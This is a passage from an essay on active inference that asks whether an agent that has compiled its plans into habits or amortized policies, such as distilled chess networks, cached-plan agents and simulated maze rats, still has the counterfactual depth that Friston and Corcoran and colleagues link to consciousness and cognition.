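# Habits, Rollouts and Counterfactual Depth: Does Planning Still Count Once It Is Compiled into a Policy?

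## Counterfactual depth and the problem that habits pose

Counterfactual depth is the extent to which an agent's model of the world covers the different futures that would follow from different actions. The idea belongs to active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience that describes perception, learning and action as a single process of statistical inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, proposes counterfactual depth as the mark of consciousness. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, use it to separate organisms that have cognition from those that merely adapt. Both proposals are hard to apply to agents that compared their options long ago, kept the results and now act without comparing them again.

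The problem arises when two chess players reach the same position and choose the same knight move in different ways. One searches thousands of continuations first. The other is a neural network trained on the results of such searches, and it computes the move from the position in a single pass through its layers.

Players of both kinds exist. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the search engine Stockfish 16 to judge positions from 10 million human games and trained networks on the judgements. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the rival Leela Chess Zero project, describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. One variant learned only to name Stockfish's preferred move, and a small version of it picked that move in about 57% of test positions. (The team's strongest network, which plays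 fast games at grandmaster level against humans, works a little differently. It scores every legal move, one pass per move, and takes the best.)

Skipping the search can save a lot of time. Ruoss and colleagues also timed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. Its policy network alone needed 4.5 milliseconds per move, while the full program, with a search of 400 simulations, needed 293. Without the search it played nearly 700 rating points worse, so the two players choose the same move in many positions but not in others. Where they do agree, the searching player compared futures before it moved. It is harder to say whether the network has any claim to the same depth, and asking that question precisely requires some defined terms.

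### Models, plans and policies

A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and the agent's own actions produce the agent's observations. Friston divides it into a likelihood, the probability of an observation given its cause, and prior beliefs about the causes. Someone standing in a dark kitchen might have a model in which a cookie jar sits on the counter, jars feel smooth and cold, and pressing the switch by the door turns on the light. The part about the switch matters most for counterfactual depth because it is about what the person's own action would cause.

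A plan is a sequence of future actions that an agent can evaluate, such as crossing the room, pressing the switch and opening the jar. A policy maps any current state or observation to an action. The active inference literature, however, uses "policy" for what this report calls a plan. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) faced the same conflict in terminology in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, since researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of learning from reward) use "policy" for the mapping. When Friston or Corcoran writes "policy", the word nearly always means "plan" in this report's sense.

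To choose among plans, an active inference agent gives each one a score, its expected free energy G. Lower is better. In its simplest form the score has two parts:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o)\,\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[\,H[\,p(o\mid s)\,]\,\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here π stands for the plan, o for the outcomes the agent would observe and s for the hidden states behind them. Risk measures how far the outcomes predicted under the plan, q(o|π), are from the outcomes the agent prefers, p(o), and it is zero when the two distributions match. Preferences appear as probabilities because the framework treats a preferred outcome as one the agent expects to meet. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit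 in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) give the example of turning on the light in a dark room, which satisfies no appetite but makes everything seen afterwards more informative. They and Mazzaglia and colleagues also subtract a third term, which favours plans that would teach the agent something about its own model, but the problem with habits arises with or without this term.

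Suppose a forager prefers to find food nine times in ten, and food is always visible where there is any, so ambiguity is zero. Staying put would yield food half the time, which gives a risk of about 0.51. Moving into the shade would yield food nine times in ten, which matches the preference and gives a risk of zero. The forager converts scores into probabilities with a function that shrinks a plan's weight exponentially as its score G rises. At a sensitivity of one, it moves into the shade with a probability of about 63%.

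Both scores require predicting what each plan would lead to. The agent usually does this with a rollout, a step-by-step simulation that it runs before acting. It starts from the present state, applies the model's prediction for the first action, then for the next, and notes what it would observe along the way. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the horizon. Three possible actions and a horizon of ten steps give 59,049 plans. Mazzaglia and colleagues call a complete search intractable in most domains, and working systems sample the promising sequences or find some way to avoid the search.

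One way around this is amortization, which means training one function on many cases so that it gives, in a single step, an answer the agent would otherwise compute afresh each time. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe this as reusing earlier computations and call the resulting map from states to actions a "habit" policy. Psychologists use "habit" more narrowly, for a learned response that the situation triggers and that persists for a time after its outcome has lost its value, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The chess network certainly has an amortized policy. Whether it also has a habit in the psychologists' sense depends on how it behaves when the value of winning changes, which can't be inferred from the fact that it answers in a single pass.

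### Friston's virus and vegan

Friston argues that anything that persists keeps returning to a small set of characteristic states. In information theory, the surprise of an event is its negative log-probability, so a thing that stays among its characteristic states keeps its surprise low. A fish on dry land is in a highly surprising state for a fish, whether or not it feels anything. Minimising surprise is mathematically the same as maximising the evidence for a model, so every living thing performs inference in a thin, technical sense. So do viruses and natural selection, which in effect tests phenotypes as hypotheses about what can survive in a given niche.

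Friston says evolution is "probably not" conscious even though it performs inference, so he needs a further condition for consciousness. His condition is temporal thickness, which is how far a system's model reaches into the future. A system needs such a model to infer the consequences of its actions, because they come after the actions themselves. The further ahead the model runs, the more possible outcomes it contains, like a decision tree that keeps branching. This branching is the counterfactual depth. A creature has to select one branch because it can do only one thing at a time.

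The virus and the vegan differ in where selection happens. Among viruses, selection acts on competing individuals in the here and now, and each virus minimises surprise but not the surprise it can expect later. Selection happens inside the vegan, which "can simulate multiple futures, under different actions" and pick the action with the least surprising outcome. Friston concludes that viruses are not conscious, however well they adapt, and that creatures with deep models plausibly are.

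Temporal depth, or thickness, is how far a model extends in time. It brings counterfactual depth only when the model includes the agent's own actions. A tide table reaches months ahead but contains no alternatives, because nothing the reader does will change the tides. Friston's model does include the agent's actions, since its purpose is to infer what they would lead to. He also uses "counterfactual" narrowly, for what has not yet happened. He contrasts this with the neuroscientist Anil Seth's usage, which he thinks may also cover rival hypotheses about what is causing one's present sensations.

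Friston offers clinical observations as evidence. People who have lost consciousness show only reflexes, which deal with the present moment, and studies of minimally conscious patients often rely on asking them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis. A patient who can imagine tennis on request is very probably conscious. But this doesn't show that someone who is imagining nothing and comparing nothing has stopped being conscious, which is the claim that habits challenge. Friston himself says at the end that it "remains to be seen" whether the distinction is useful.

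### Three creatures and a line for cognition

Corcoran and colleagues ask which organisms have cognition, rather than some more general ability to adapt. They answer using three imaginary microbes, each with a richer generative model than the one before.

The minimal creature resembles the bacterium *E. coli*. It has a fixed expectation that nutrients will be plentiful, and it can either run (keep swimming in the same direction) or tumble (turn at random and set off again). When its receptors detect less food than expected, it tumbles. This takes little computation and works tolerably well. But the creature keeps no record of where it has been and cannot tell a real decline from a brief fluctuation, so it sometimes tumbles out of a good stream unnecessarily.

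The hierarchical creature also has an internal clock and a second level of inference, which tracks slow changes behind the fast ones. It lives in a fluid that thickens on cold nights, so swimming takes more energy. At first it treats the extra effort as a sign of a bad location and tumbles more. Over many cycles it learns to link the effort with a phase of the clock and moves its energy-intensive chemistry to the warmer hours. It now prepares for night before the temperature falls, and does so even on evenings that stay warm. It anticipates the cold but never weighs one course of action against another. If it were moved from a European winter to an Australian summer, it would keep the wrong hours until it slowly retuned.

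The counterfactual creature can consider what would happen under different conditions. It is sensitive to light, and strong sun may dry up the patch where it feeds. Before tumbling, it simulates the move in a world with much scattered sunlight and in one with little, then judges which world is closer to the actual one. If it picks the sunny world, it stays in the shade even as food there runs low, and risks a tumble only when the food is nearly gone. Unlike the other two creatures, it can also act purely to find something out.

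Corcoran and colleagues place the boundary of cognition between the hierarchical and the counterfactual creature. The criterion is formal and rules out no species in advance. A real bacterium would count as cognitive if experiments showed that it seeks out information to plan its later foraging, but not if simpler learning explained the same behaviour. Corcoran and colleagues also concede that the boundary may not exist. If sophisticated thought just emerges as regulation grows more elaborate, a single sliding scale would describe it better.

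This claim is separate from Friston's, though both rest on the same machinery and Corcoran and colleagues cite his essay. A creature could satisfy one without the other. Corcoran and colleagues point out that perception and learning, in their sense, need not involve any conscious experience, and their criterion for cognition does not mention experience either. Someone who drives home by a familiar route, without comparing it to any other, may well not be *thinking* about the route. That is a fairly safe thing to say, but it would be much riskier to say that the driver is not conscious.

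### What happens when the simulating stops

Simulation takes time and energy. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they assume that the benefits of planning outweigh these demands over the long run. They also list ways an agent can reduce the demands, including the "habitisation of behaviour under stable and predictable conditions". This is a sensible remedy, but it creates a problem for the criterion. Their counterfactual creature counts as cognitive because it simulates alternatives, which is also how Friston's vegan differs from the virus. Yet in a stable world, an agent of this kind does better by simulating less and less, and its behaviour may not change at all as it does so.

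One way to ease the difficulty is to emphasize the word "can". Whyte and colleagues, a group that includes Friston, Corcoran and Hohwy, do roughly this in their later theory. They hold that a belief is conscious because it can inform a choice among plans, and they expressly deny that it must actually be the target of such a choice. On this view, the driver's beliefs could still be conscious while he drives out of habit. But the claim only separates conscious from unconscious beliefs within a creature that already has some process for choosing among plans, and Whyte and colleagues stay agnostic about systems vastly different from humans and similar animals. It therefore doesn't settle whether the chess network is conscious, because the network may have no such process for its internal states to inform.

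The same difficulty arises with the microbes. After a few hundred bright days, the counterfactual creature might simply head for the shade whenever strong light strikes it, no longer comparing a sunny world with a dim one because the comparison always came out the same way. A hierarchical creature might acquire the same response by slow tuning, without ever having simulated anything. The proposed boundary of cognition separates these two creatures, even though neither would be running a simulation on the next bright morning.

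## Four things "counterfactually deep" can mean

The two microbes that head for the shade on a bright morning are doing the same thing at that moment, but they acquired the response differently, the first through past simulation and the second through slow tuning. They also differ in what they could do if the light became ambiguous, because only the first could start comparing possible worlds again. Their internal states may also represent different things about the sun and the drying patch.

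Any of these facts could be what makes an agent "counterfactually deep", and each gives a different reading of the phrase. The readings are easier to compare as conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, with the bar set low, at two alternatives:

- On the *process reading*, an agent is counterfactually deep at a given moment if and only if it is then simulating what would follow from at least two different actions or plans, and comparing the results in order to choose.
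- On the *capacity reading*, an agent is counterfactually deep if and only if it already has the parts and the model it needs to simulate and compare alternatives, so that it could start without anyone rebuilding or retraining it. It need not be doing so now.
- On the *content reading*, an agent is counterfactually deep if and only if some of its internal states represent what would follow from at least two different actions, and its choice depends on those states. Any procedure for getting from the states to the choice will do.
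- On the *history reading*, an agent is counterfactually deep if and only if its present way of choosing results from earlier simulation and comparison of alternatives. What happens inside it now is irrelevant.

An agent that meets the process condition also meets the capacity and content conditions. If it is simulating, it is able to simulate, and a simulation that decides a choice represents futures that shape that choice. The reverse doesn't hold, so if an agent has stopped simulating, it follows only that it fails the process condition. The history condition is independent of the other three. A newly built planner making its first choice can meet those three without having simulated anything before.

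Depth also comes in degrees, and each reading measures something different. Suppose an agent samples 50 of its 59,049 possible plans before it acts. On the process reading, its depth is those 50 plans. On the capacity reading, it is the number of plans the agent could consider if it needed to. On the content reading, it is the number of futures the agent's states distinguish as it chooses. On the history reading, it is the number of possibilities the agent's past searches covered, which may be in the millions.

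The content condition requires the choice to depend on the represented futures. Otherwise, an agent that never consulted its model would count as deep just for having one. In the models that Whyte and colleagues describe, a transition matrix stores how hidden states would change under each plan, and it keeps storing those alternatives even when a habit bypasses it.

### What the proposals commit to

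The capacity reading fits Corcoran and colleagues best. They locate cognition in "the agent's capacity to disengage from the present", and elsewhere call it a "capacity (or competence)". They define counterfactual processing as the activity of simulating what the organism would sense if it carried out a certain plan in a certain possible world, but a creature counts as cognitive because it is *capable* of this activity. The capacity reading also fits their footnote on habits, since an organism that forms habits keeps its architecture for simulating and runs it less. On the process reading, the organism would save energy by ceasing to be cognitive for a while, and nothing in the paper suggests that they mean this.

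Friston is harder to place. He describes a capacity when he writes "can simulate multiple futures" and when he says that a non-conscious version of himself could not entertain a thought experiment. Yet he begins by treating consciousness as a process, like the weather, and his glossary defines it as the process of inference. He also suggests that the thickness of a person's model changes between sleep and waking, and that people lose consciousness when their models become as thin as a virus's. Someone in dreamless sleep can still plan in the sense that she will do so again tomorrow, so Friston must mean either a more immediate ability or the activity of planning itself.

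Friston doesn't discuss habit in his essay. This is a little surprising, because he illustrates a thick model with a routine. He has a latte every morning in the park outside his office and attends midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus revisits its states over far shorter periods. He doesn't say whether he ever considers an alternative to the latte.

Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *'Seeing the Dark'*, separate two properties that could both be called depth. In the first, temporal stability, the upper levels of a hierarchical model track things that change slowly, as the microbe's clock tracked warm days and cold nights. The second, temporal thickness, is how far ahead the agent projects its own course of action. They tie the degree of consciousness to thickness alone. Sophisticated perception therefore can't give an agent that acts from habit this kind of depth, however slow and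 abstract the features it tracks.

This still leaves open whether the agent has to be planning or only able to plan. Limanowski and Friston write of "active planning", which suggests the process reading, but in the same passage they describe thickness as "the ability to plan and explore several possible futures". They also require a model that can entertain beliefs about several potential actions and their outcomes, which is close to the content reading. Their wording therefore gives some support to all three readings.

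Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference I*, give the clearest statement of the process reading. They define conscious agents as ones that "implement rapid simulations of possible futures (and pasts)" to select a plan within a few hundred milliseconds. Their main argument depends on this requirement. In every cycle of perception, the agent has about 200 milliseconds to compute a weighted sum over the courses of action open to it. The number of separate groups of neurons required grows with the number of variables, plans and models. One earlier model needed 16 groups for a simple task with four target locations and four time steps.

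Adding up firing rates is also hard for realistic neurons. In another earlier simulation, 1,260 model neurons added them tolerably well after averaging over 1,008 trials. From this, Wiest and Puniani estimate that a brain would need about a million neurons to do as well in a single trial. They conclude that ordinary neural signalling is probably too slow, and propose that quantum processes inside neurons perform the computation.

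Wiest and Puniani admit that the estimates are not conclusive. A more basic weakness is their assumption that a conscious brain evaluates its options afresh in every cycle. If stored habits could supply most of the answers, and the brain simulated only when needed, it would be under less time pressure and this part of the case for a quantum mechanism would be weaker. They also describe depth more loosely, measuring it partly by the number of trajectories "available to the agent for consideration", and an agent can have trajectories available without considering them.

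Whyte and colleagues commit most firmly to the capacity reading, though they apply it to individual beliefs and not to whole agents. On their account, a belief need only be able to inform a choice among plans. They compare this to dispositional theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious because of what it is poised to do. The belief must also change slowly enough to outlast momentary changes in sensation, and be precise enough to distinguish between possible states of the world. They explicitly deny that a belief has to be the target of a selection. This denial should carry more weight than their slogan "To See is to Look", which suggests that some selection must always be happening, since looking is something a person does.

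A related theory outside active inference, presented in the 2019 paper *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, identifies the function of consciousness with an "ability to generate possibly counterfactual representations", but it uses "counterfactual" more broadly than Friston does. Holding a past image in short-term memory counts, even though it involves no alternative actions, so an agent could have this ability and still fail the capacity reading as defined here.

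None of these works adopts the history reading. Friston's contrast between viruses and vegans rules out at least the version that counts natural selection as the relevant history, because natural selection shaped every reflex but selects between systems, not within one. The history reading is still worth considering because it is the only one on which compiling a plan into a policy automatically preserves depth.

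### Five cases

Examples make the differences easier to see. The first is a rat that has pressed a lever for food so often that it now does so from habit. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) explains habitual and goal-directed behaviour within one scheme, where precision (roughly, the confidence the brain assigns to a belief or prediction) regulates both. On this account, the rat may well keep its planning machinery while it acts from habit. The second is a driver who compared two routes to work years ago and now makes every turn without thinking.

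The other three play chess. One is the network that learned to output Stockfish's top move in a single pass. Another is the same network with a search module installed but switched off. The last is an imaginary lookup table that lists one move for every possible position, filled in from the results of a search.

| Case | Process | Capacity | Content | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrained rat | No, while it presses from habit | Yes, if its planning system is intact | Doubtful | Only if it planned its early presses |
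| Driver on a familiar road | Not about the route | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Distilled chess network | No explicit rollout | No | Depends on what its layers represent | Yes, if another system's search counts |
| Same network, search module switched off | No | Yes, for network and module together | As for the network alone | As for the network alone |
| Lookup table | No | No | No, it lists moves and no futures | Yes, if another system's search counts |

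Some entries need qualifying. The driver isn't comparing routes, but she may be comparing gaps in the traffic or deciding which mirror to check. The rat's history is uncertain because an animal can learn to press a lever through reward alone, without ever simulating the outcome. Only evidence about the chess network's layers can show whether it does something like a search within its single pass. Ruoss and colleagues' strongest network scores each legal move in turn and picks the best. It meets half of the process condition because it compares alternatives without stepping through any of them.

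No case gets a clear yes in the process column, but every case, even a table, could get a yes in the history column. Two people could agree on every fact about a compiled policy and still disagree about its depth because they read the term differently. The capacity column groups the rat and the driver with the chess program that has a search module. It separates that program from the bare network, although the two choose the same moves while the module is off.

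### Depth that comes and goes

Suppose a grandmaster thinks for ten minutes, sacrifices a rook, and on her next turn instantly recaptures a pawn because nothing else makes sense. On the process reading, she is counterfactually deep during the ten minutes but not during the recapture. Likewise, AlphaZero is deep only during the fraction of a second its search takes.

This may be tolerable for a criterion of cognition. People start and stop thinking all day, and it sounds natural to say that the grandmaster didn't think about the recapture. It fits consciousness much less well, because experience doesn't seem to stop whenever a decision is easy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, suggests that the body's continuous self-regulation may give consciousness its stability, and contrasts this with the intermittent inference of most current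 AI systems. If this is right, consciousness can't depend only on bouts of simulation and must also have a steadier process underlying them.

A defender of the process reading could reply that some selection is always going on. The driver who no longer chooses her route still chooses where to look, and Whyte and colleagues count eye movements and shifts of attention among an agent's plans. But this reply works only if some simulation always accompanies habitual behaviour, an empirical claim that would need its own evidence. Even then, it would show only that the driver plans as far ahead as her next glance, which is far less than the horizons that interest Friston.

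Another option is to count over a longer period, just as a novelist is writing a book even while she sleeps. This requires choosing a period. Ten minutes would cover the grandmaster's recapture but not the driver, who last compared routes years ago. A period long enough to include the driver makes the process reading very similar to the history reading.

Friston accepts that depth varies, since he expects it to fall at night. But a daily rhythm is much slower than a change from one decision to the next, and nothing in his essay implies that depth drops whenever a waking person does something routine.

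### Whose ability, and is it blocked or absent?

The capacity reading removes the flicker, but it requires a decision about which system has the ability. When the search module is switched off, the chess network can't search, but the whole program, which includes the module, still can. The module could instead run on another computer that the program calls over the internet, or it could be deleted while the engineer who wrote it stays available to write it again. Somewhere across these cases, the program stops having the ability itself and only has surroundings that could help it search.

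One workable rule is that the module belongs to the agent if the agent's own states can start it once it is enabled and its results feed into the agent's choice. By this rule, a search module belongs to a program that runs it whenever the program's two best moves look equally good, and the chess engine on a phone belongs to a weak player who checks it at every difficult move. Philosophers who think that minds can extend into notebooks and phones will accept the phone example, while others will want a further condition, perhaps that the module be physically part of the agent.

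When a search module is disabled, the ability to search may be either blocked or absent. An ability is blocked if removing an obstacle would restore it, and absent if someone would have to build or train something new. A pianist with her arm in a cast has a blocked ability to play, while a person who has never had a lesson lacks the ability, however talented she is. By this test, the ability to search is blocked if the module is switched off and absent if someone has deleted it.

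Whether blocked abilities should count depends on the purpose of the criterion, and the two main proposals require opposite answers. Corcoran and colleagues want to sort kinds of creature. They list crows and their relatives among the animals that show signs of counterfactual sensitivity, and a crow in dreamless sleep is still that kind of creature, so a blocked ability has to count. Friston wants to explain when someone is conscious. A sleeping person still has everything she needs to plan when she wakes, but he expects her counterfactual depth to collapse while she sleeps, so a blocked ability can't be enough for his purpose.

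To explain that collapse, Whyte and colleagues propose that the levels of the brain's model become disconnected from one another in non-REM sleep, which takes the temporally deep level "offline". The level still exists but hardly updates its beliefs, and they think this plausibly corresponds to the loss of consciousness. A search module that is switched off is in much the same position. It might make the chess program a cognitive system by Corcoran and colleagues' standard, if a standard written for organisms extends to programs at all. But while the module is off, it would not strengthen the case that the program is conscious.

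The capacity reading is also limited, particularly for habits, because it applies to the agent as a whole and doesn't distinguish between the things the agent does. On this reading, the driver is as deep when she sneezes as when she plans a holiday. Her compiled route makes no difference, since she would be just as deep if she had copied the route from a neighbour.

### What it takes to represent a future

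Corcoran and colleagues mention a rabbit that might time her foraging to balance food against predators, although she may be unable to represent or evaluate these concerns explicitly. The trade-off could be implicit in her daily rhythm. Her behaviour is suited to the consequences of foraging at different times, but she need not have an internal state that represents what would happen if she went out at noon. The content reading has to distinguish this rabbit from one that does represent the danger at noon. Watching them in a stable environment won't be enough, because they may behave identically.

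Finding information about the future inside the agent is also not enough. A chess position already fixes which continuations are legal, so a sufficiently clever observer could work out possible futures from almost any faithful encoding of the board. A better test is to find a state that seems to represent a particular future, alter it, and check whether the agent's choice changes as it should if the agent now expected something different. To satisfy the condition as stated, this has to work for at least two actions, including at least one the agent doesn't take. Experimenters can run this test on neural networks, where they can change an internal value and leave everything else alone.

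When a network scores every legal move, each score summarises how the game is likely to go after that move. If a bare score counts as representing a future, then on the content reading nearly anything that ranks its options is counterfactually deep.

It seems better to require that the representation can distinguish between equally good futures. A 62% chance of winning is the same number whether the win would come from an attack on the king or from a pawn that promotes forty moves later. A representation of the future would differ between these cases. Expected free energy, G, is also a single number, so it fails this test, but the predicted outcomes from which an active inference agent calculates G pass it. An agent that has stored only the scores of its old plans has therefore lost the predictions that met the requirement.

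### Depth by descent

If a faulty machine wrote random numbers to a disk and they happened to match the weights of the distilled chess network exactly, the accidental network would perform the same computations as the trained one and play the same moves. On the history reading, only the trained network is counterfactually deep.

Some properties do depend on origin, which is why a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. But Friston, like Corcoran and colleagues, uses depth to explain what agents do and can do. Corcoran and colleagues' examples include working out in advance how to cope with a puncture on the way to work, and switching to the apple pie when the tiramisu has sold out. A difference that doesn't affect present or future behaviour does little to explain such abilities.

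The history reading also counts too many things as counterfactually deep. If an engineer compares several designs before building a thermostat, the thermostat's dispositions result from simulating alternatives. Evolved reflexes don't qualify this way, because natural selection acts on real variants, not simulated ones. The obvious fix is to require that the agent did the simulating itself, which matches Friston's view that the relevant selection happens within one system. This excludes the thermostat but still counts the driver as deep.

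The repair also excludes the distilled chess network, since Stockfish did the searching. But it would admit AlphaZero's policy network, at least as part of AlphaZero, because that network learned from searches the program had run itself. Two networks could then play equally well, with very similar internal workings, and differ in depth only because one learned from its own program's searches and the other from another program's. It would also be unclear whether a copy of AlphaZero's weights on a new machine counts as deep, since the copy never ran the searches.

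## How active inference turns plans into habits

The conclusion that the rat and the driver fail the process condition assumes that an agent acting from habit has stopped comparing its options. That is the usual picture of habit, but not every model fits it. Active inference models implement habits in at least three ways. In the first, the agent still scores every plan, but its habit outweighs the scores. In the second, it looks up an old answer and skips some or all of the scoring. In the third, it trains a neural network to imitate its planner.

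### A habit that outvotes the plans

An active inference agent infers what it is going to do in much the same way as it infers what is in front of it. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, treat a habit as one more hypothesis in this inference. Before the agent has observed anything on a given trial, the probability of each hypothesis is

$$P(\pi) = \sigma\big(\ln E(\pi) - \gamma\,G(\pi)\big)$$

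The softmax function σ is the exponential conversion that the forager used, scaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The term γ, which Friston and colleagues call precision, is the agent's sensitivity to G. E is a prior that grows with use, because the agent counts how often it has followed each plan. Not every model includes E. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) mentions it in a footnote, as an extra term that some active inference works add.

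Suppose a commuter can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. Her γ is 1, and G is 1 for the bridge and 3 for the tunnel. If she has used both equally often, E makes no difference and she takes the bridge with probability 0.88. If roadworks then swap the two scores, that probability falls to 0.12. But if she had instead taken the bridge on 49 of her last 50 trips, E would be 0.98 for the bridge and 0.02 for the tunnel, and she would still take the bridge with probability 0.87 after the swap.

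She has taken the roadworks into account. She had to simulate both routes to get her scores, and the same scores would have sent her through the tunnel if she had used both routes equally. But her past choices count for more. On the formula's logarithmic scale, 49 to 1 favours the bridge by about 3.9, while the new scores favour the tunnel by only 2. If γ were 2, the scores would count for 4 and the probability of the bridge would drop to 0.47. The simulation still affects the probabilities when her past choices outweigh it, since without the roadworks she would have taken the bridge with a probability of 0.997.

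On the process reading, then, this commuter is counterfactually deep while she crosses the bridge out of habit.

In the full model, a habit is a policy that gives the next state from the current one at any time, rather than just a familiar plan with more weight. It competes with plans. The agent learns the habit by observing its own behaviour. At the end of each trial, it adds up the transitions it has inferred, and these counts determine the habit's transition probabilities.

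Once observations arrive, the competition also depends on how well each hypothesis explains what has happened so far. This can favour the habit over a plan that prescribes the same moves. Suppose the agent is at the second location on its usual route. Under the plan's transitions, it may have just arrived or may have been there already, whereas under the habit it must have come from the start. The habit explains the same events with less complexity, so the evidence for it is stronger. This advantage does not depend on what either hypothesis predicts about the future.

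Friston and colleagues tested the model on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. Food is in one of the two upper arms, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat can make two moves and can't leave an upper arm once it has entered, so if it doesn't know where the food is, it should visit the cue first. It has ten plans and one habit. The food stayed on the same side for 64 trials, and the habit's probability rose until the rat followed it routinely. At trial 48, they changed the rat's preferences so that it preferred a previously neutral outcome. The rat carried on as before, and every repetition strengthened the habit.

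In another run, they made the same change after 16 trials, when the habit was still weak. This time the rat changed its behaviour at once, before sampling the devalued food. It later formed a habit that suited its new preferences.

Psychologists use devaluation to detect habits in real animals, and by that test the rat devalued at trial 48 has a habit. Yet nothing in the equations makes it stop scoring its plans. The computing time per trial, which stands in for reaction time, falls as the habit takes over, so the habit saves some work. But a response that survives devaluation doesn't show that simulation has stopped, because the agent may still be simulating the alternatives and giving the results too little weight. Behaviour is generally weak evidence on this question. Friston and colleagues concede that their theory probably makes no new behavioural predictions, since any behaviour is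 optimal under some prior preferences.

A small change to the model would also end the simulation. Statisticians sometimes discard hypotheses that are far less probable than the best one, a rule known as Ockham's window. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, suggest that a sufficiently probable habit could exclude the alternatives in the same way. The commuter would then take the bridge without ever scoring the tunnel, though an observer would see almost no difference.

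### Habits that seek information

The rat's habit in the 64-trial run included an unnecessary detour to the cue. The food never moved, so the rat could have learned to go straight to it, and in a version of the simulation without habit learning it did so after about 20 trials. With habit learning, the rat kept visiting the cue even after it was no longer unsure where the food was, because it had formed the habit while it was still unsure.

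In a different simulation, the food switched sides at random between trials, which made the detour to the cue worthwhile. After about 16 trials of checking the cue, the rat acquired a habit of going from the centre to the cue, and then to whichever arm the cue indicated. Friston and colleagues call this an epistemic habit because it gathers information. They compared it with the solution from dynamic programming, a standard method for computing the best action in every state. That solution was to go straight to the food, which the rat can do reliably only if it knows which side the food is on. When Friston and colleagues added a clear signal at the starting point, the habit no longer differed from the dynamic programming solution.

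Friston and colleagues conclude that the main line between habits and planning should be drawn between belief-free and belief-based choices. Researchers usually draw it between "model-free" control, which relies on values learned by trial and error, and "model-based" control, which predicts the consequences of actions. A belief-free choice depends only on the current state of the world, while a belief-based choice also depends on what the agent believes and how sure it is. For example, an owl that knows where a mouse is can fly straight at it, but an owl that doesn't know should first move to a vantage point overhead. The mouse may be in the same place both times, so a rule that assigns one action to each state of the world can't cover both cases.

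An epistemic habit doesn't fit neatly into either category. The rat acquired it through belief-based planning, and visiting the cue makes sense only for an animal that lacks information. But the rat has stored a mapping between states, which includes the move from the centre to the cue without any estimate of how much the rat would learn from the cue.

This makes it harder to apply the test that Corcoran and colleagues use for bacteria, which treats information-seeking as a sign of cognition. A rat with an epistemic habit seeks information on every trial and uses it correctly on its next move, and it would still do this if someone deleted all ten of its plans.

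The habit has an advantage over any single plan because it contains a response to each thing the cue might show. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) points out that the traditional method scores each fixed sequence of actions separately and so ignores the agent's ability to react later. "Visit the cue, then go left" looks like a poor plan if the cue may well point right. In a maze designed to expose this weakness, an agent that scored fixed sequences visited the cue in only 66% of episodes and otherwise settled for a safe option. Methods that took later reactions into account performed almost perfectly.

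So a habit can cover several possible futures, but that does not satisfy the content reading, which requires the consequences of at least two different *actions*. The rat's habit covers two things the world might do and has one response to each. For any given state, it predicts only the step the rat will take. While the rat's plans are still running, the rat as a whole represents the alternatives and meets the condition, if only weakly, but the habit alone does not.

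### A cache that skips the evaluation

If an agent's preferences and environment stay the same, the value of G for a given plan from a given state doesn't change either, so recalculating it is wasted effort. Maisto and colleagues start from this idea. Their agent converts its G scores into probabilities, as before, and then saves the probability of each plan in each state. When a plan's saved probability is above 0.9, the agent can follow that plan without a full evaluation.

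They tried this in a larger maze, with ten locations, four possible food sites and 17 plans. Each trial requires four choices. Without a cache, the agent repeats the same steps at every choice: it estimates where it is and which site is currently in use, predicts one step ahead, follows every plan to its end to calculate G, and selects an action. The food is at one site for the first 20 trials and moves to another at trial 21. Even at the right site it appears only 95% of the time, so failing to find it there once doesn't prove that it has moved.

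Maisto and colleagues compared three versions of the cache, which differ in how much of the routine the agent completes before using a saved result. The times are averages over repeated simulations.

| Version | What the agent does before using the cache | Mean time per trial | Choices that become habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache at action selection | Recalls the situation at the end of the last trial | 0.0054 s | The whole trial at once |
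| Cache at planning | Estimates its present state and predicts one step ahead | 0.0060 s | The last choice, then earlier ones, but never the first |
| Cache at evaluation | Follows plans forward until it reaches a state with a reliable saved result | 0.0083 s | All four about equally |

With the cache at action selection, an agent acting from habit simulates nothing, so there are no new scores for the habit to outweigh. With the cache at evaluation, the agent still looks ahead and makes what Maisto and colleagues call "prospective counterfactual predictions", but its search ends sooner. A chess player does something similar when she calculates only until she reaches an endgame she knows is won. Caching at planning falls between the two, since the agent considers the places it might reach next but doesn't follow any plan to its end.

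These three agents therefore differ in depth on the process reading, even though they are all using habits and perform similarly. The slowest takes about one and a half times as long as the fastest, and it spends part of the extra time simulating.

The cache saves a probability for ranking each plan, but not where the plan would lead, so the agent fails the content condition when it takes its action straight from the cache. Maisto and colleagues describe this cached mode as essentially stimulus and response.

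### How the cached agent recovers

With the cache at action selection, habits took over at around trial 5. When the food moved at trial 21, the agent kept going to the old site for about four trials. Its uncertainty about which site was in use then rose, and it went back to full planning, found a plan that worked and had a new habit by around trial 30. The plan for the first site remained largely intact because the cache keeps separate entries for separate situations.

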